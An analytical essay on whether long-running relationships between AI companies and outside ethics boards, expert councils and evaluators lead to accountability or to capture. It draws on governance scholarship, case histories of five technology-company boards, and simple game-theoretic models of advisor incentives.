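# Do Long Relationships Between AI Developers and Outside Advisors Build Accountability or Capture?

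## What are outside advisors to AI developers, and what would count as accountability or capture?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often consult outside advisors, meaning people or groups not on their staff who regularly advise on, review or test their work. An advisor may be an ethics board that debates whether to sell a product to the police, a council of psychologists that comments on how a chatbot answers distressed teenagers, or a laboratory that tests a new model for dangerous abilities before release. Some of these relationships last for years, with the same people meeting the same managers, picking up the company's vocabulary and reading its confidential documents. In many cases, the company pays them.

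An advisor who comes to know a company well through long contact of this kind may ask better questions and remember old promises, so that the company has to answer for what it does. Or the advisor may slowly start to see matters as the company does and stop challenging it. Social scientists call the first outcome accountability and the second capture. They developed both ideas mainly by studying governments and regulated industries, so the definitions need some adapting before they apply to a private company and the advisors it invites.

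### The main kinds of advisor

An ethics board is a standing group, commonly a mix of academics, lawyers and campaigners, that considers whether the company ought to do something at all. The police-equipment maker Axon convened one in 2018. An expert council has a narrower brief and supplies specialist knowledge, as does the council on well-being that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in 2025. External evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test the system itself. Typical terms look like this:

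| | Ethics board | Expert council | External evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The company | The company, by specialism | The company, or a government body by agreement |
| Who pays | The company | The company, or nobody | The company, donors or the state |
| What it sees | Briefings and proposals that managers select | Questions and drafts that managers bring | The model, sometimes also records and staff |
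| What it may publish | Varies: own reports, or nothing | Seldom anything in its own name | Findings, often after company review |
| What it can block | Usually nothing | Nothing | Nothing directly, though a bad result may trigger the company's own release rules |

Exceptions exist in every column. Meta's Oversight Board, for instance, can overturn the social-media company's decisions on individual posts. The names are also a poor guide, since a "council" with the right to publish its findings, subject to any review the company requires, can have more leverage than a "board" without that right. The third row arguably deserves more attention than it gets, because if managers choose what a board hears, even independent members cannot object to a project nobody has mentioned to them.

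### Accountability

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble a dustbin filled with good intentions, and proposed a narrow meaning that an observer could check. Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union officials and agencies, but the actor can be an organisation, and the definition applies fairly easily to a company. The AI developer is the actor, and the ethics board or evaluator is the forum if the other conditions hold.

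Outside advice often does not amount to accountability. A company that publishes a safety report is being transparent, which helps those who hold it to account but does not ensure that anyone in particular will scrutinise the report. A company that asks a panel's opinion before a launch is consulting, which Bovens classed separately because consultation informs a future decision, while accountability requires the company to justify what it has already done. Bovens left open the empirical question of how many public panels and stakeholder groups provide full accountability, since the possibility of judgement and sanction is often missing.

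Scholars disagreed about that last element. Some held that reporting, explaining and debating were enough. Bovens sided with those who required that the actor could face consequences, even if none followed, because otherwise the actor is merely passing on information. Consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity or a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office can usually do little to force a ministry to stop wasting money, but it reports to a parliament that can. Bovens called this arrangement diagonal accountability.

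Suppose a purely advisory board's charter requires the company to brief it every quarter. The company does so, explains its decisions, answers questions, hears the board's frank verdict, and then carries on as planned. If the board's opinions stay confidential, reach no regulator or company director, and trigger no internal rule when they are negative, the company faces no consequence and the relationship falls short of accountability. A fairly small change would be enough to fix this, such as a right for the board to publish its opinions or a duty to send adverse ones to a body with real powers. Members can also resign in public, which is a consequence of a sort, but each can do so only once, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from saying why.

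Meeting the definition shows only that some accountability exists. Bovens offered three criteria for judging how good it is: whether it gives elected bodies control over those in office, whether it curbs abuse of power, and whether it helps an organisation learn. An arrangement can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a council that teaches engineers a lot about eating disorders may be excellent for learning but no check on a management determined to go ahead with a harmful launch.

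### Capture

The idea of capture owes much to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Limits tended to be stricter where the average rail haul was short, because trucks competed hardest there. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 7,000 pounds for a truck serving two or more railway stations, but 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one and so did not compete with the railway. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article, though readers have associated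 the two ever since.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as regulation moving, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the intent and action of the industry itself. Stigler had inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss thought this inference far too easy, because an industry may gain by coincidence, by official error, or as a by-product of a rule that serves everyone. Anyone alleging capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, demonstrate a shift away from it, and show that the industry, beyond having a motive, sought the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

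Carpenter and Moss illustrate the gap between suspicion and proof with an 1892 letter that bears on long relationships. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against seeking the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission became, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as evidence that the railways controlled the commission, but Carpenter and Moss note that it shows only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted the commission would come to favour them.

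For an outside advisor, capture means a lasting shift of conduct away from the interest the advisor exists to serve and towards the company's. This definition adapts the idea of regulatory capture in two ways. First, Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested reading the public interest from the laws that set a regulator's task, but an advisor has at best a charter or a contract, and where that document is vague, a charge of capture is hard to support. Second, the definition does not require intent. Carpenter and Moss discuss "cultural capture", in which repeated dealings lead an overseer to think like the overseen, perhaps without being fully aware of it, but they would call this capture only if firms had deliberately worked for the result. With advisors, the drift may well come from friendship and habit, without anyone at the company planning it, and the people the advisor was supposed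 to protect lose out either way. Intent still matters when choosing a remedy, because a ban on gifts would not prevent drift that comes from friendship.

Under these definitions, accountability describes an arrangement and capture describes how the overseer behaves within it, so they are not opposites. A board whose members are independent and have no power is not captured, but it does not provide accountability either. If a board has a veto it no longer wants to use, the arrangement still has the form of accountability, but the board is captured.

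### Co-optation

Philip Selznick, an American sociologist, looked at the relationship from the side of the organisation that invites outsiders in. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal corporation set up in 1933 to build dams, generate power and develop a poor rural region. The Authority made it a principle to work through local institutions. Selznick saw in this a process he called co-optation, in which an organisation absorbs outsiders into its leadership or policy-making structure to avert a threat to its stability or existence.

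He distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation that needs legitimacy, or a convenient channel to the public, gives outsiders visible positions and some of the work but keeps control of decisions. The Authority's voluntary farmers' associations were of this type. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives real influence, without advertising it, to outsiders strong enough to do it serious damage. The Authority handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the main farmers' lobby, and in return gained protection from a powerful local bloc. But the agricultural interests also shaped its policy, turning it against other federal farm agencies and against keeping a broad strip of public land around the reservoirs.

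*Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) traces a line of research on organisations as sites of struggle between interest groups back to Selznick's book. One later test, *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, used five years of performance data from 500 organisations and found support for the idea that individual partners in a public body's network can bias its actions towards its better-off clients. Public bodies are quite different from AI companies, but the point about strength applies to both. An ethics board whose members can offer only their reputations is a candidate for formal co-optation. A government testing body, or a large customer with its own reviewers, might secure informal co-optation, in which the company gives in to outside pressure.

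### Bribery, ethics washing and honest persuasion

Bribery is payment for a particular act. It can be a means of capture, but a single bribed decision is not the lasting shift that capture involves, and capture can happen without payment. Carpenter and Moss list threats of political or legal retaliation, implicit bribes, and the gradual social influence of repeated contact as possible mechanisms.

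A company engages in ethics washing when it uses the appearance of ethical oversight to gain credit or avert regulation without changing its conduct. It can do this without capturing its advisors, by announcing an advisory board and then ignoring it. The advisors may be entirely sincere, and blunt, distinguished and visibly independent advisors bring better publicity than compliant ones.

Honest persuasion is the hardest of these to tell from capture, because in both cases an advisor who used to disagree with the company now agrees. The advisor has been honestly persuaded if they changed their mind for reasons that bear on the question and that a stranger to the company could examine and accept. A wish to stay on good terms with the company is not such a reason, even when the advisor sincerely believes the conclusion it leads to.

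### The advisor who stops objecting

A hypothetical case shows how much applying the definitions depends on evidence. A company sells a companion chatbot, and a child psychologist sits on its expert council. At every meeting in the first year, the psychologist objects to a feature that makes the chatbot plead for a few more minutes when a teenager says goodnight. After three years the objections stop, and the meeting minutes don't record why.

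The objections may have ended because the product improved. If so, the company's records should show that the feature changed before the objections ended, and tests by someone outside the company should find that the chatbot now lets teenagers leave. The psychologist would still object to the original version if shown it again.

Perhaps the psychologist learned something from new evidence, such as a trial showing that teenagers slept no worse with the unchanged feature than without it. If so, there should be a dated document recording that evidence. Other child psychologists with the same data and no tie to the company should lean the same way, and the psychologist should by now be equally relaxed about a rival's chatbot that does the same thing.

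The company may instead have won the psychologist over, with no change in the feature or the evidence. The psychologist might have been influenced by a renewed contract, an invitation to a smaller and more interesting committee, or three years of friendly dinners. The strongest sign would be that the psychologist still condemns the feature when a competitor has it. To satisfy Carpenter and Moss, one would also need evidence that the company helped bring about the shift, such as a pattern of inviting back only the members whose criticism had softened.

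Asking the psychologist would be of limited help, because people whom a company has won over in this way may not know it. The silence may also have a more ordinary explanation. The psychologist may have started raising the objection in private calls, or may have concluded after a dozen meetings that nobody was going to act on it. The second case would point to a failure of accountability without capture, since the objection had no consequence. More than one explanation can apply, as when the company softens the pleading a little and a friendly advisor treats the small improvement as a large one.

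### Both outcomes in one relationship

The same relationship can produce accountability on one issue and capture on another. Suppose that over the same three years the psychologist forced the company to explain, in a published reply, why its chatbot had mishandled messages about self-harm, and the company rewrote its procedures as a result. That would be accountability on self-harm, even if there was capture on the goodnight feature. The split would not be surprising if the feature earns money and the self-harm procedures do not. Moss and Carpenter say in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that capture in government similarly varies in degree and kind across agencies and regulations.

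Their earlier distinction between weak and strong capture offers one way to judge such a mixture. Capture is weak if special interests reduce the benefit of oversight but the public is still better off than with none, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping the arrangement or replacing it entirely. By that measure the psychologist is probably worth having. But comparing an outside advisor with no oversight may make the advisor look too good. Olney valued the railway commission partly because it satisfied the popular demand for supervision and so shielded the railways from harsher laws. If legislators decide not to act because a council exists, the council should be compared with the law they would otherwise have passed.

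## What became of the ethics boards that technology companies set up?

Five boards at technology companies have enough of a public record to compare. DeepMind Health and Twitter announced theirs in February 2016, Axon in 2018, Google in 2019 and OpenAI in October 2025. Only OpenAI's still exists, and the other four did not all close for the same reasons. The companies also differed considerably in what they let members see and publish.

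### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers, 2016 to 2018

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, opened a health division in February 2016. The division's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerts hospital staff to acute kidney injury, which is sudden kidney damage that causes no symptoms at first. In late 2015, the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), had sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients for testing the app.

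When DeepMind launched DeepMind Health, it also announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers on unusually generous terms. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), members signed no non-disclosure agreement, could talk to the press at any time, chose their own topics, and had £50,000 a year from the company to hire experts without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to the increase. They served unpaid, as a mark of independence, and their one obligation was to publish an annual report. The weak point was that DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had picked all nine himself, though none had worked with him before and he wrote that he wanted people who would yell at the company.

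Some press accounts, such as Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, present the panel as a reaction to the scandal over the patient records. DeepMind (2017) said it had invited the reviewers long before any criticism, and the dates support this. *New Scientist* published the first critical article in April 2016, and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, did not rule until July 2017.

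The panel's first report came out within days of that ruling. Its security consultants found eleven weaknesses, ten of them minor and one of medium severity. Its clinical reviewers liked the technology but thought the company had underestimated how complicated hospitals are. The panel also commissioned a legal opinion on the patient records, which concluded that DeepMind had only processed data on the Royal Free's behalf. Any breach of data-protection law was therefore the hospital's responsibility, and the panel said it would not comment on it further. The Commissioner found that the Royal Free had broken the law, and agreed with the opinion about DeepMind's legal role.

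The privacy campaign group medConfidential likened the report to an alibi. It argued that ways of testing software without confidential records already existed and that DeepMind had not used them. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the reviewers seemed unsure how the company applied AI to medical records. The legal conclusion was sound, but the panel had promised to hold DeepMind to a higher standard than the law, and on the most contentious question it applied only the legal standard. DeepMind itself went further than the panel that week, admitting that it had neglected patients and the public and "got that wrong".

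The company's written reply, DeepMind's *Independent Reviewers*, addressed the recommendations one at a time. DeepMind promised to publish all future NHS contracts with minimal redactions and to fix the security weaknesses. Earlier comments from the panel had already led it to meet many of the medical royal colleges, the professional bodies for doctors. But it said the medium-severity weakness posed no material risk because it tightly controlled server logins. It also disagreed that Streams raised new questions about monitoring doctors' performance, because existing hospital systems already recorded when staff did things. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, asked critics not to hold back. The exchange met most of Bovens's requirements for accountability, because the company explained itself in public to people who could question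 it and publish a judgement.

In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked harder questions about the business. It set out twelve principles, on matters from privacy to reasonable profit, and DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against them every year. The panel praised the company's work with patients but objected that paying them in shop vouchers disadvantaged the poorest. It still did not know how DeepMind Health intended to make money. It also pointed out that the company's website promised never to connect patient data to Google accounts or services, although a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel asked what would happen if Google's parent company, Alphabet, ordered the division to do something it had promised not to do. It recommended finding ways to make voluntary commitments survive a change of leadership or a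 decision by the owner.

King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, answered that the company would share its ideas on the business model once they were more developed, and that its contracts legally restricted what it could do with the data. The second answer did not really address the panel's question, which was about promises that went beyond the contracts.

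The panel's terms also changed that year. Members began to receive £6,157 annually, the rate for an NHS non-executive director, which they could give to charity. DeepMind's head of applied AI gained the final say over new appointments. The reviewers agreed to give five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, which gave the company time to prepare its reply but no power to block publication. Three new members replaced three of the originals, and the chair, the former MP Julian Huppert, stepped down under a limit the panel had set for itself.

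Five months after the second report, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google, but did not mention the reviewers. The panel's closure emerged through the press. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent* reported the company's explanation that the panel was a governance structure for a UK entity, and the division was about to become part of a global one. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* argued that the move weakened DeepMind's commitment to keep its distance from Google. DeepMind replied that its contracts, and their restrictions on patient data, remained in force. Both statements can be true, since the contracts survived the reorganisation but the voluntary panel did not. According to Medical Device Network,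 Google announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done.

The reviewers can fairly take credit for the security fixes and the meetings with the royal colleges, but not for the stricter contract with the Royal Free, which DeepMind signed in November 2016, after the press criticism and before the panel had reported. The panel and the regulator's investigation probably both contributed to the improvement in public engagement, since they pushed in the same direction at the same time.

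### Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, 2019

Google announced its AI ethics council on 26 March 2019 and cancelled it on 4 April. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that the council's eight members were to meet four times that year to consider issues such as military uses of AI and algorithms that treat groups of people unequally. Members would serve unpaid, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

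The dispute was over the council's members. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigration. Others objected to the head of a drone company. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew, saying the council was not the right forum for him to do this work. In its closing statement, Google said the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways of getting outside opinions (reproduced in Becker's Hospital Review, *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*).

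Protests ended Google's council before it ever met, so it gave no advice. The episode is evidence about how companies choose members, but not about what happens to advisors over time.

### Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, 2016 to 2022

Twitter's council lasted nearly seven years, longer than any of the others. It began with more than forty organisations and individual experts, including the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, and Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity. Members advised the company without pay on harassment, child protection and free expression. The council had no say over individual posts or accounts and published no reports of its own, so it was closer to a standing consultation list than a board.

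In October 2017 the magazine *Wired* obtained an email in which Twitter's head of safety policy told the council about tougher rules on intimate images posted without consent, hateful symbols and violent groups. Members heard about the rules before the public did and could comment on them, but it was a user boycott that had prompted the changes. The previous week, users had boycotted Twitter after it locked the account of the actor Rose McGowan, who was posting about the film producer Harvey Weinstein, and the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had promised stricter rules in response. The council may have improved the wording, but no public record shows that it led Twitter to make a decision that hurt its business.

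By 2019 some members felt that Twitter had stopped even consulting them, and they wrote to Dorsey to complain that the company was ignoring them. Later that year Twitter split the council into smaller groups by subject and recruited more members. The council eventually had about a hundred.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut its staff heavily. On 8 December three council members, Eirliani Abdul Rahman, Anne Collier and Lesley Podesta, resigned publicly, saying that users' safety and well-being were declining. Musk accused them of having refused for years to act on child exploitation, although the council had never had the power to remove anything. Four days later the company dissolved the council by email, less than an hour before the remaining members were due to meet Twitter staff by video. It said that it was reconsidering how to bring in outside views and that the council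 was not the best structure for that.

Members had been complaining of neglect three years before Musk arrived, so this ending can't be put down to him alone. There is little evidence on whether the advisors were captured. Three resignations show that some were still willing to criticise the company openly after years of contact. The other hundred or so stayed, perhaps out of loyalty, to keep a channel open for the people they represented, or because a volunteer role that took little time was not worth resigning from.

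### Axon's AI Ethics Board, 2018 to 2022

Axon, an American company, makes body cameras for police officers and the Taser, a weapon that incapacitates people with an electric shock. Its ethics board, which first met in 2018, included academics, civil-liberties advocates and people with experience of policing. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, helped run it. Axon funded the board, appointed its members and let them publish reports under the board's own name, but they could not block a product.

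In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras. It said the technology was not yet reliable enough and performed worse on women and people of colour. Axon announced at the same time that it would not sell face-matching on its cameras for now.

Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a company following advice that might cost it money. But Axon gave up only a possible product, not one it was already selling, and said it would continue its research. Political opposition to face recognition was also growing. San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using it the month before, and California later prohibited it on police body cameras for three years from January 2020. Axon may have been heading toward the same decision anyway, but the board gave it a reasoned case and an occasion to announce the decision publicly.

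Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for about three years after the board ended. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of roughly 7,000 people. Axon called the trial early field research and said it was not launching a product. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, said the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside testing.

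The drone dispute went differently. Axon had been discussing a drone that could fire a Taser with the board for more than a year. In May 2022, the members voted 8 to 4 against a limited pilot in which police forces would use the drone when it might spare an officer from using a gun. On 24 May, a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings, and a camera network that would give police a live view inside.

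The board had not reviewed any such plan. Members who heard about it shortly before the announcement had pleaded with the company to hold back. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, defended the announcement as a way to start a public debate about an urgent problem. On 5 June, after several days of criticism, he said Axon was pausing the work in light of the feedback. The next day, nine of the board's twelve members announced their resignations. They wrote that Axon had traded on the tragedy and that they had lost faith in it as a responsible partner. They also acknowledged that it had listened to them in earlier years, for instance on face recognition. Smith thought it was unfortunate that they had left before the company could address their questions.

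The 8 to 4 vote alone did not stop Axon, which announced a more ambitious project within weeks. The public reaction, including open objections from board members, stopped that project, and the knowledge that most of the board was about to leave may have contributed. Nobody outside the company can say how much each factor mattered.

The vote is better evidence about capture than the pause. After four years of meetings, two-thirds of the board opposed an idea that the chief executive cared about a great deal. The other four members' votes for the pilot do not suggest that the company had won them over, since the proposal was narrow and there was a respectable argument for a device that might reduce police shootings.

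Axon later formed an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council and expanded its drone business. It bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small indoor drones for tactical police teams, in 2023, and Dedrone, which detects hostile drones, in 2024. It also works with the manufacturer Skydio on drones that fly ahead of officers to emergency calls. None of these deals was for a Taser drone, the one product the pause covered, and Axon never promised to stay out of the wider drone business.

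### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, since 2025

OpenAI introduced its well-being council on 14 October 2025, while facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* listed eight members from psychology, psychiatry and related fields. The absence of a suicide-prevention specialist drew immediate comment, including in Belanger's *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* (2025). OpenAI's founding statement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), offered regular check-ins and recurring meetings and said, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The statement set no terms for payment, length of service or publication.

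Hours after that introduction, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversation to adults. His own staff had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, every member opposed it, though the company had already told them it intended to go ahead. They argued that erotic chat could make users emotionally dependent on the product and that minors would get around the age checks. One member, with earlier suicides in mind, warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

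OpenAI postponed the launch in early March and shelved it indefinitely by the end of the month. Headlines credited the advisors among others. The council was one of several sources of pressure, though the sequence of events makes it look as if the council won. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that engineers could not stop models trained on sexual material from producing illegal scenarios. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths.

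Flaws in the age checks might have been enough on their own to delay the launch. The Decoder reported that the system at times mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults, and that there were about 100 million under-age users a week. If both figures held at once, some 12 million young people could have reached the erotic mode. OpenAI said that it wanted to work on other products first, that internal concerns and technical challenges played a part, and that it would do long-term research before deciding. OpenAI still meant to proceed after hearing the council's unanimous objection in January, so the later pressures probably mattered more than the objection. The objection may still have given more influence to employees who already had doubts.

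In September 2026 ChatGPT's adult-content option still had no launch date, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported from Brazil. ChatGPT continued to refuse requests for such content, though OpenAI has not withdrawn the idea.

OpenAI has more readily accepted the council's less contentious advice. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted several of its future members on which parental controls to build first and how to word the alert that tells parents their child may be in distress. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI credits the council with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify when they may need support. Members also reviewed a guide for families, according to Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities*. Such advice can do real good, and following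 it seldom requires the company to give up revenue.

By June 2026 OpenAI's page about the council named six members. OpenAI now identifies one of the two missing, the psychiatrist Sara Johansen, as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. The page gives no reason for the absence of the other, the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski. Hiring an advisor is not capture in itself, and Johansen may have more influence inside the company than she had on the council. But she can no longer serve as an outside check, and her former colleagues have seen that the role can lead to a job at the company.

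A smaller example of blurred roles came in October 2026, when council member Mathilde Cerioli spoke at an OpenAI event on teenagers and AI that the company's chief global affairs officer moderated. *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026) covered the discussion for Education Week. The screen-reader description of the article's photograph identifies Cerioli only as chief scientist of the non-profit everyone.AI and omits her seat on OpenAI's council.

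### Comparing the five boards

| | DeepMind Health | Google | Twitter | Axon | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | February 2016 to November 2018 | 9 days in 2019 | February 2016 to December 2022 | 2018 to June 2022 | Since October 2025 |
| Who appointed | Suleyman at first; later a joint panel, with DeepMind's final approval | Google | Twitter | Axon | OpenAI |
| Who paid | Nobody at first, then DeepMind; it funded the panel's work throughout | Nobody; members unpaid | Nobody; members unpaid | Axon | Not stated |
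| Publication right | Full, later with five days' notice outside the annual report | Company summary planned | No reports of its own | Own reports | None announced |
| Costly advice followed | None clear; cheaper advice often followed | None given | None on record | Face recognition kept off body cameras from 2019 | Erotic chat shelved, with several other causes |
| How it ended | Closed when the unit moved to Google | Cancelled after protests over members | Dissolved by email under a new owner | Nine of twelve resigned | Still active, with six members listed in June 2026 |

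Only Twitter's and Axon's boards are good evidence of what a long relationship does. DeepMind's panel is partial evidence, because it lasted under three years and had begun to replace its members when it closed. OpenAI's council is little more than a year old, which is too new to show this.

In the three longer cases, the public record suggests that advisors did not soften with time. DeepMind's reviewers asked more awkward questions in their second year than in their first, Axon's board rejected a project the company favoured in the board's fourth year, and some of Twitter's advisors ended in open conflict with the company. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because resignations and split votes make news, while a board that gradually stopped objecting would give journalists little to report. None of the companies published regular minutes that would let outsiders count objections each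 year. Suleyman, at least, had also sought outspoken people, who may soften more slowly than most.

The record is clearer on accountability, which was uneven and depended on how much a company would have to give up to follow the advice. DeepMind published contracts and fixed its servers, and OpenAI took suggestions on how to word a message to parents. When the advice affected the parent company's control or a product the chief executive had personally taken up, the companies delayed acting on it or overrode it. DeepMind never said how its promises would survive an order from Alphabet. Axon and OpenAI eventually halted the products their advisors had opposed, but only after the objections had spread well beyond the board. The main exception is Axon's 2019 decision on face recognition, when the company had nothing on sale to withdraw.

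## Why might repeated dealings make an advisor stricter or softer?

The five boards' records are too thin to show whether long contact makes an advisor stricter or softer, and theory gives good reasons to expect either. An advisor who will meet the same managers for years has something to lose by offending them, and they lose something if the advisor walks out or stops believing them. Both therefore have a motive to keep a bargain that no court would enforce, whether it is "tell us the truth and we will fix it" or "go easy on us and we will ask you back". Either bargain can last for decades. Game theorists call this general result the folk theorem (Ayres and Braithwaite, *Tripartism*, 1991).

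### What the future is worth to an evaluator

Suppose that an evaluator's relationship with a developer is worth 10 a year to the evaluator, counting fees, access to unreleased models and the standing that access brings. Next year counts 0.8 as much as this year, the year after that 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 as much, and so on. With no fixed end, the future of the relationship is worth

10 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 10 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 40.

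The evaluator now finds something embarrassing. A blunt report would bring a one-time gain of 15 over a softened one, perhaps in respect from other researchers or interest from new donors, but it would also make the developer more likely to end the relationship. If bluntness raises that chance by p, the expected loss is 40p, so softening serves the evaluator's interest when p is more than 15/40, or 37.5 percentage points. Below that figure, even an evaluator who considered only its own interest would report bluntly.

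If a contract cannot be renewed and has two years or less left, bluntness is the better choice even if the developer is certain to retaliate. The future is worth only 8 with one year left and 14.4 with two, both less than 15. With three years left, it is worth about 19.5, and softening is better if bluntness raises the risk of retaliation by more than about 77 percentage points. This assumes that the evaluator wants nothing else from the company. An evaluator who hopes for a job there has reason to care about the relationship after the contract ends.

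The 0.8 can reflect impatience, doubt that the relationship will continue, or both. John Scholz, a political scientist whose model Ayres and Braithwaite built on, got this figure by multiplying how much a person values later rewards relative to present ones by the perceived chance of another round. An evaluator who values next year as highly as this one, but sees a one-in-five chance that the relationship will end anyway, also arrives at 0.8. If that chance rises to one in two, the future is worth 10 × 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 10, and softening is no longer worthwhile.

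A law that guarantees access changes p instead. If the developer must admit the evaluator regardless of its last report, the evaluator risks nothing by being blunt. A partial guarantee also helps. Suppose the law secures access worth 6 a year, while fees and invitations worth 4 remain at the developer's discretion. The amount at stake falls to 16, and the threshold rises to 15/16, or about 94 points.

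The risk of exposure discourages softening. Suppose an evaluator would lose 50 in reputation if a softened report were discovered, and the chance of discovery is one in five. The expected loss is 10, so softening has to bring in more than 25 instead of 15, and the threshold rises to 62.5 points. At a one-in-two chance of discovery, softening is never worthwhile. Delay weakens this deterrent considerably. If discovery would come five years later, the expected loss of 10 shrinks to about 3.3 in today's terms, and the threshold drops to 46 points. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) similarly doubted that distant and uncertain lawsuits could outweigh the immediate rewards company auditors get from pleasing a client.

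These calculations don't include the number of years the two sides have already worked together. An advisor who is about to retire after ten years has less reason to soften a report than a new advisor who hopes to stay that long. In practice, people who have worked together for a long time often expect to continue, so it is easy to confuse the length of the past relationship with its expected future.

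### What a credible evaluator is worth to the company

The company faces a similar calculation. Suppose that having a credible evaluator is worth 20 a year to the company, because customers, insurers and legislators trust its products more, and that the company also values each year at 0.8 times the year before. The future years of the relationship are then worth 80 to it today. The evaluator advises delaying a launch, which would cost the company 60. If ignoring the advice would certainly make the evaluator leave and explain why, the company should delay, because it would lose 80 to save 60. If the chance of that is only one in two, the expected loss is 40 and the company should launch. A confidentiality agreement that keeps a departing evaluator quiet therefore reduces the company's expected loss from ignoring advice.

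Companies in a race may also care less about later years. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it, or its money to run out, might give next year's benefits half the weight of this year's. The credible evaluator is then worth 20 in total to the company, which will ignore any advice that costs more. This is one possible reason the technology companies followed their boards' cheap advice more readily than the expensive advice.

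The 20 a year also depends on whether outsiders can tell a soft evaluator from a strict one. If they cannot, the company gets the same credit from either and will prefer the soft one. If they can, a soft evaluator's approval carries no weight, and a company with a safe product has a commercial reason to want a strict one.

### Collusion between the overseer and the overseen

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) sets out the standard model of a dishonest bargain. A principal who wants to know the truth employs a supervisor to watch the agent who does the work. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence and can hide it but not forge it. If the evidence would cost the agent 60, the agent will pay up to 60 to have it hidden. The principal can prevent the deal by rewarding disclosure with at least as much as the agent would offer, or by reducing what the agent gains from concealment.

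Secret payments are rarely that efficient. If the agent can reward the supervisor only through favours and flattering invitations, 60 spent may be worth only 30 to the supervisor, so the principal can offer a smaller reward for honesty. But Tirole's remedy requires a principal who is separate from the agent. When a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, there is no separate principal to reward disclosure. A government, an insurer or a group of large customers would have to do so.

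Tirole assumed that the supervisor and the agent would keep their secret promises to each other. Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, asked how they could, since neither can sue if the other breaks a promise. In Martimort's model, repeated interaction makes them keep their promises, so capture develops over the life of an agency. This gives a logical basis for Olney's prediction about the railway commission. But an old agency need not end up captured, because the long-run outcome depends on how patient the politicians, the regulator and the firm are and on what each of them knows, and the agency's rules limit what the industry can achieve.

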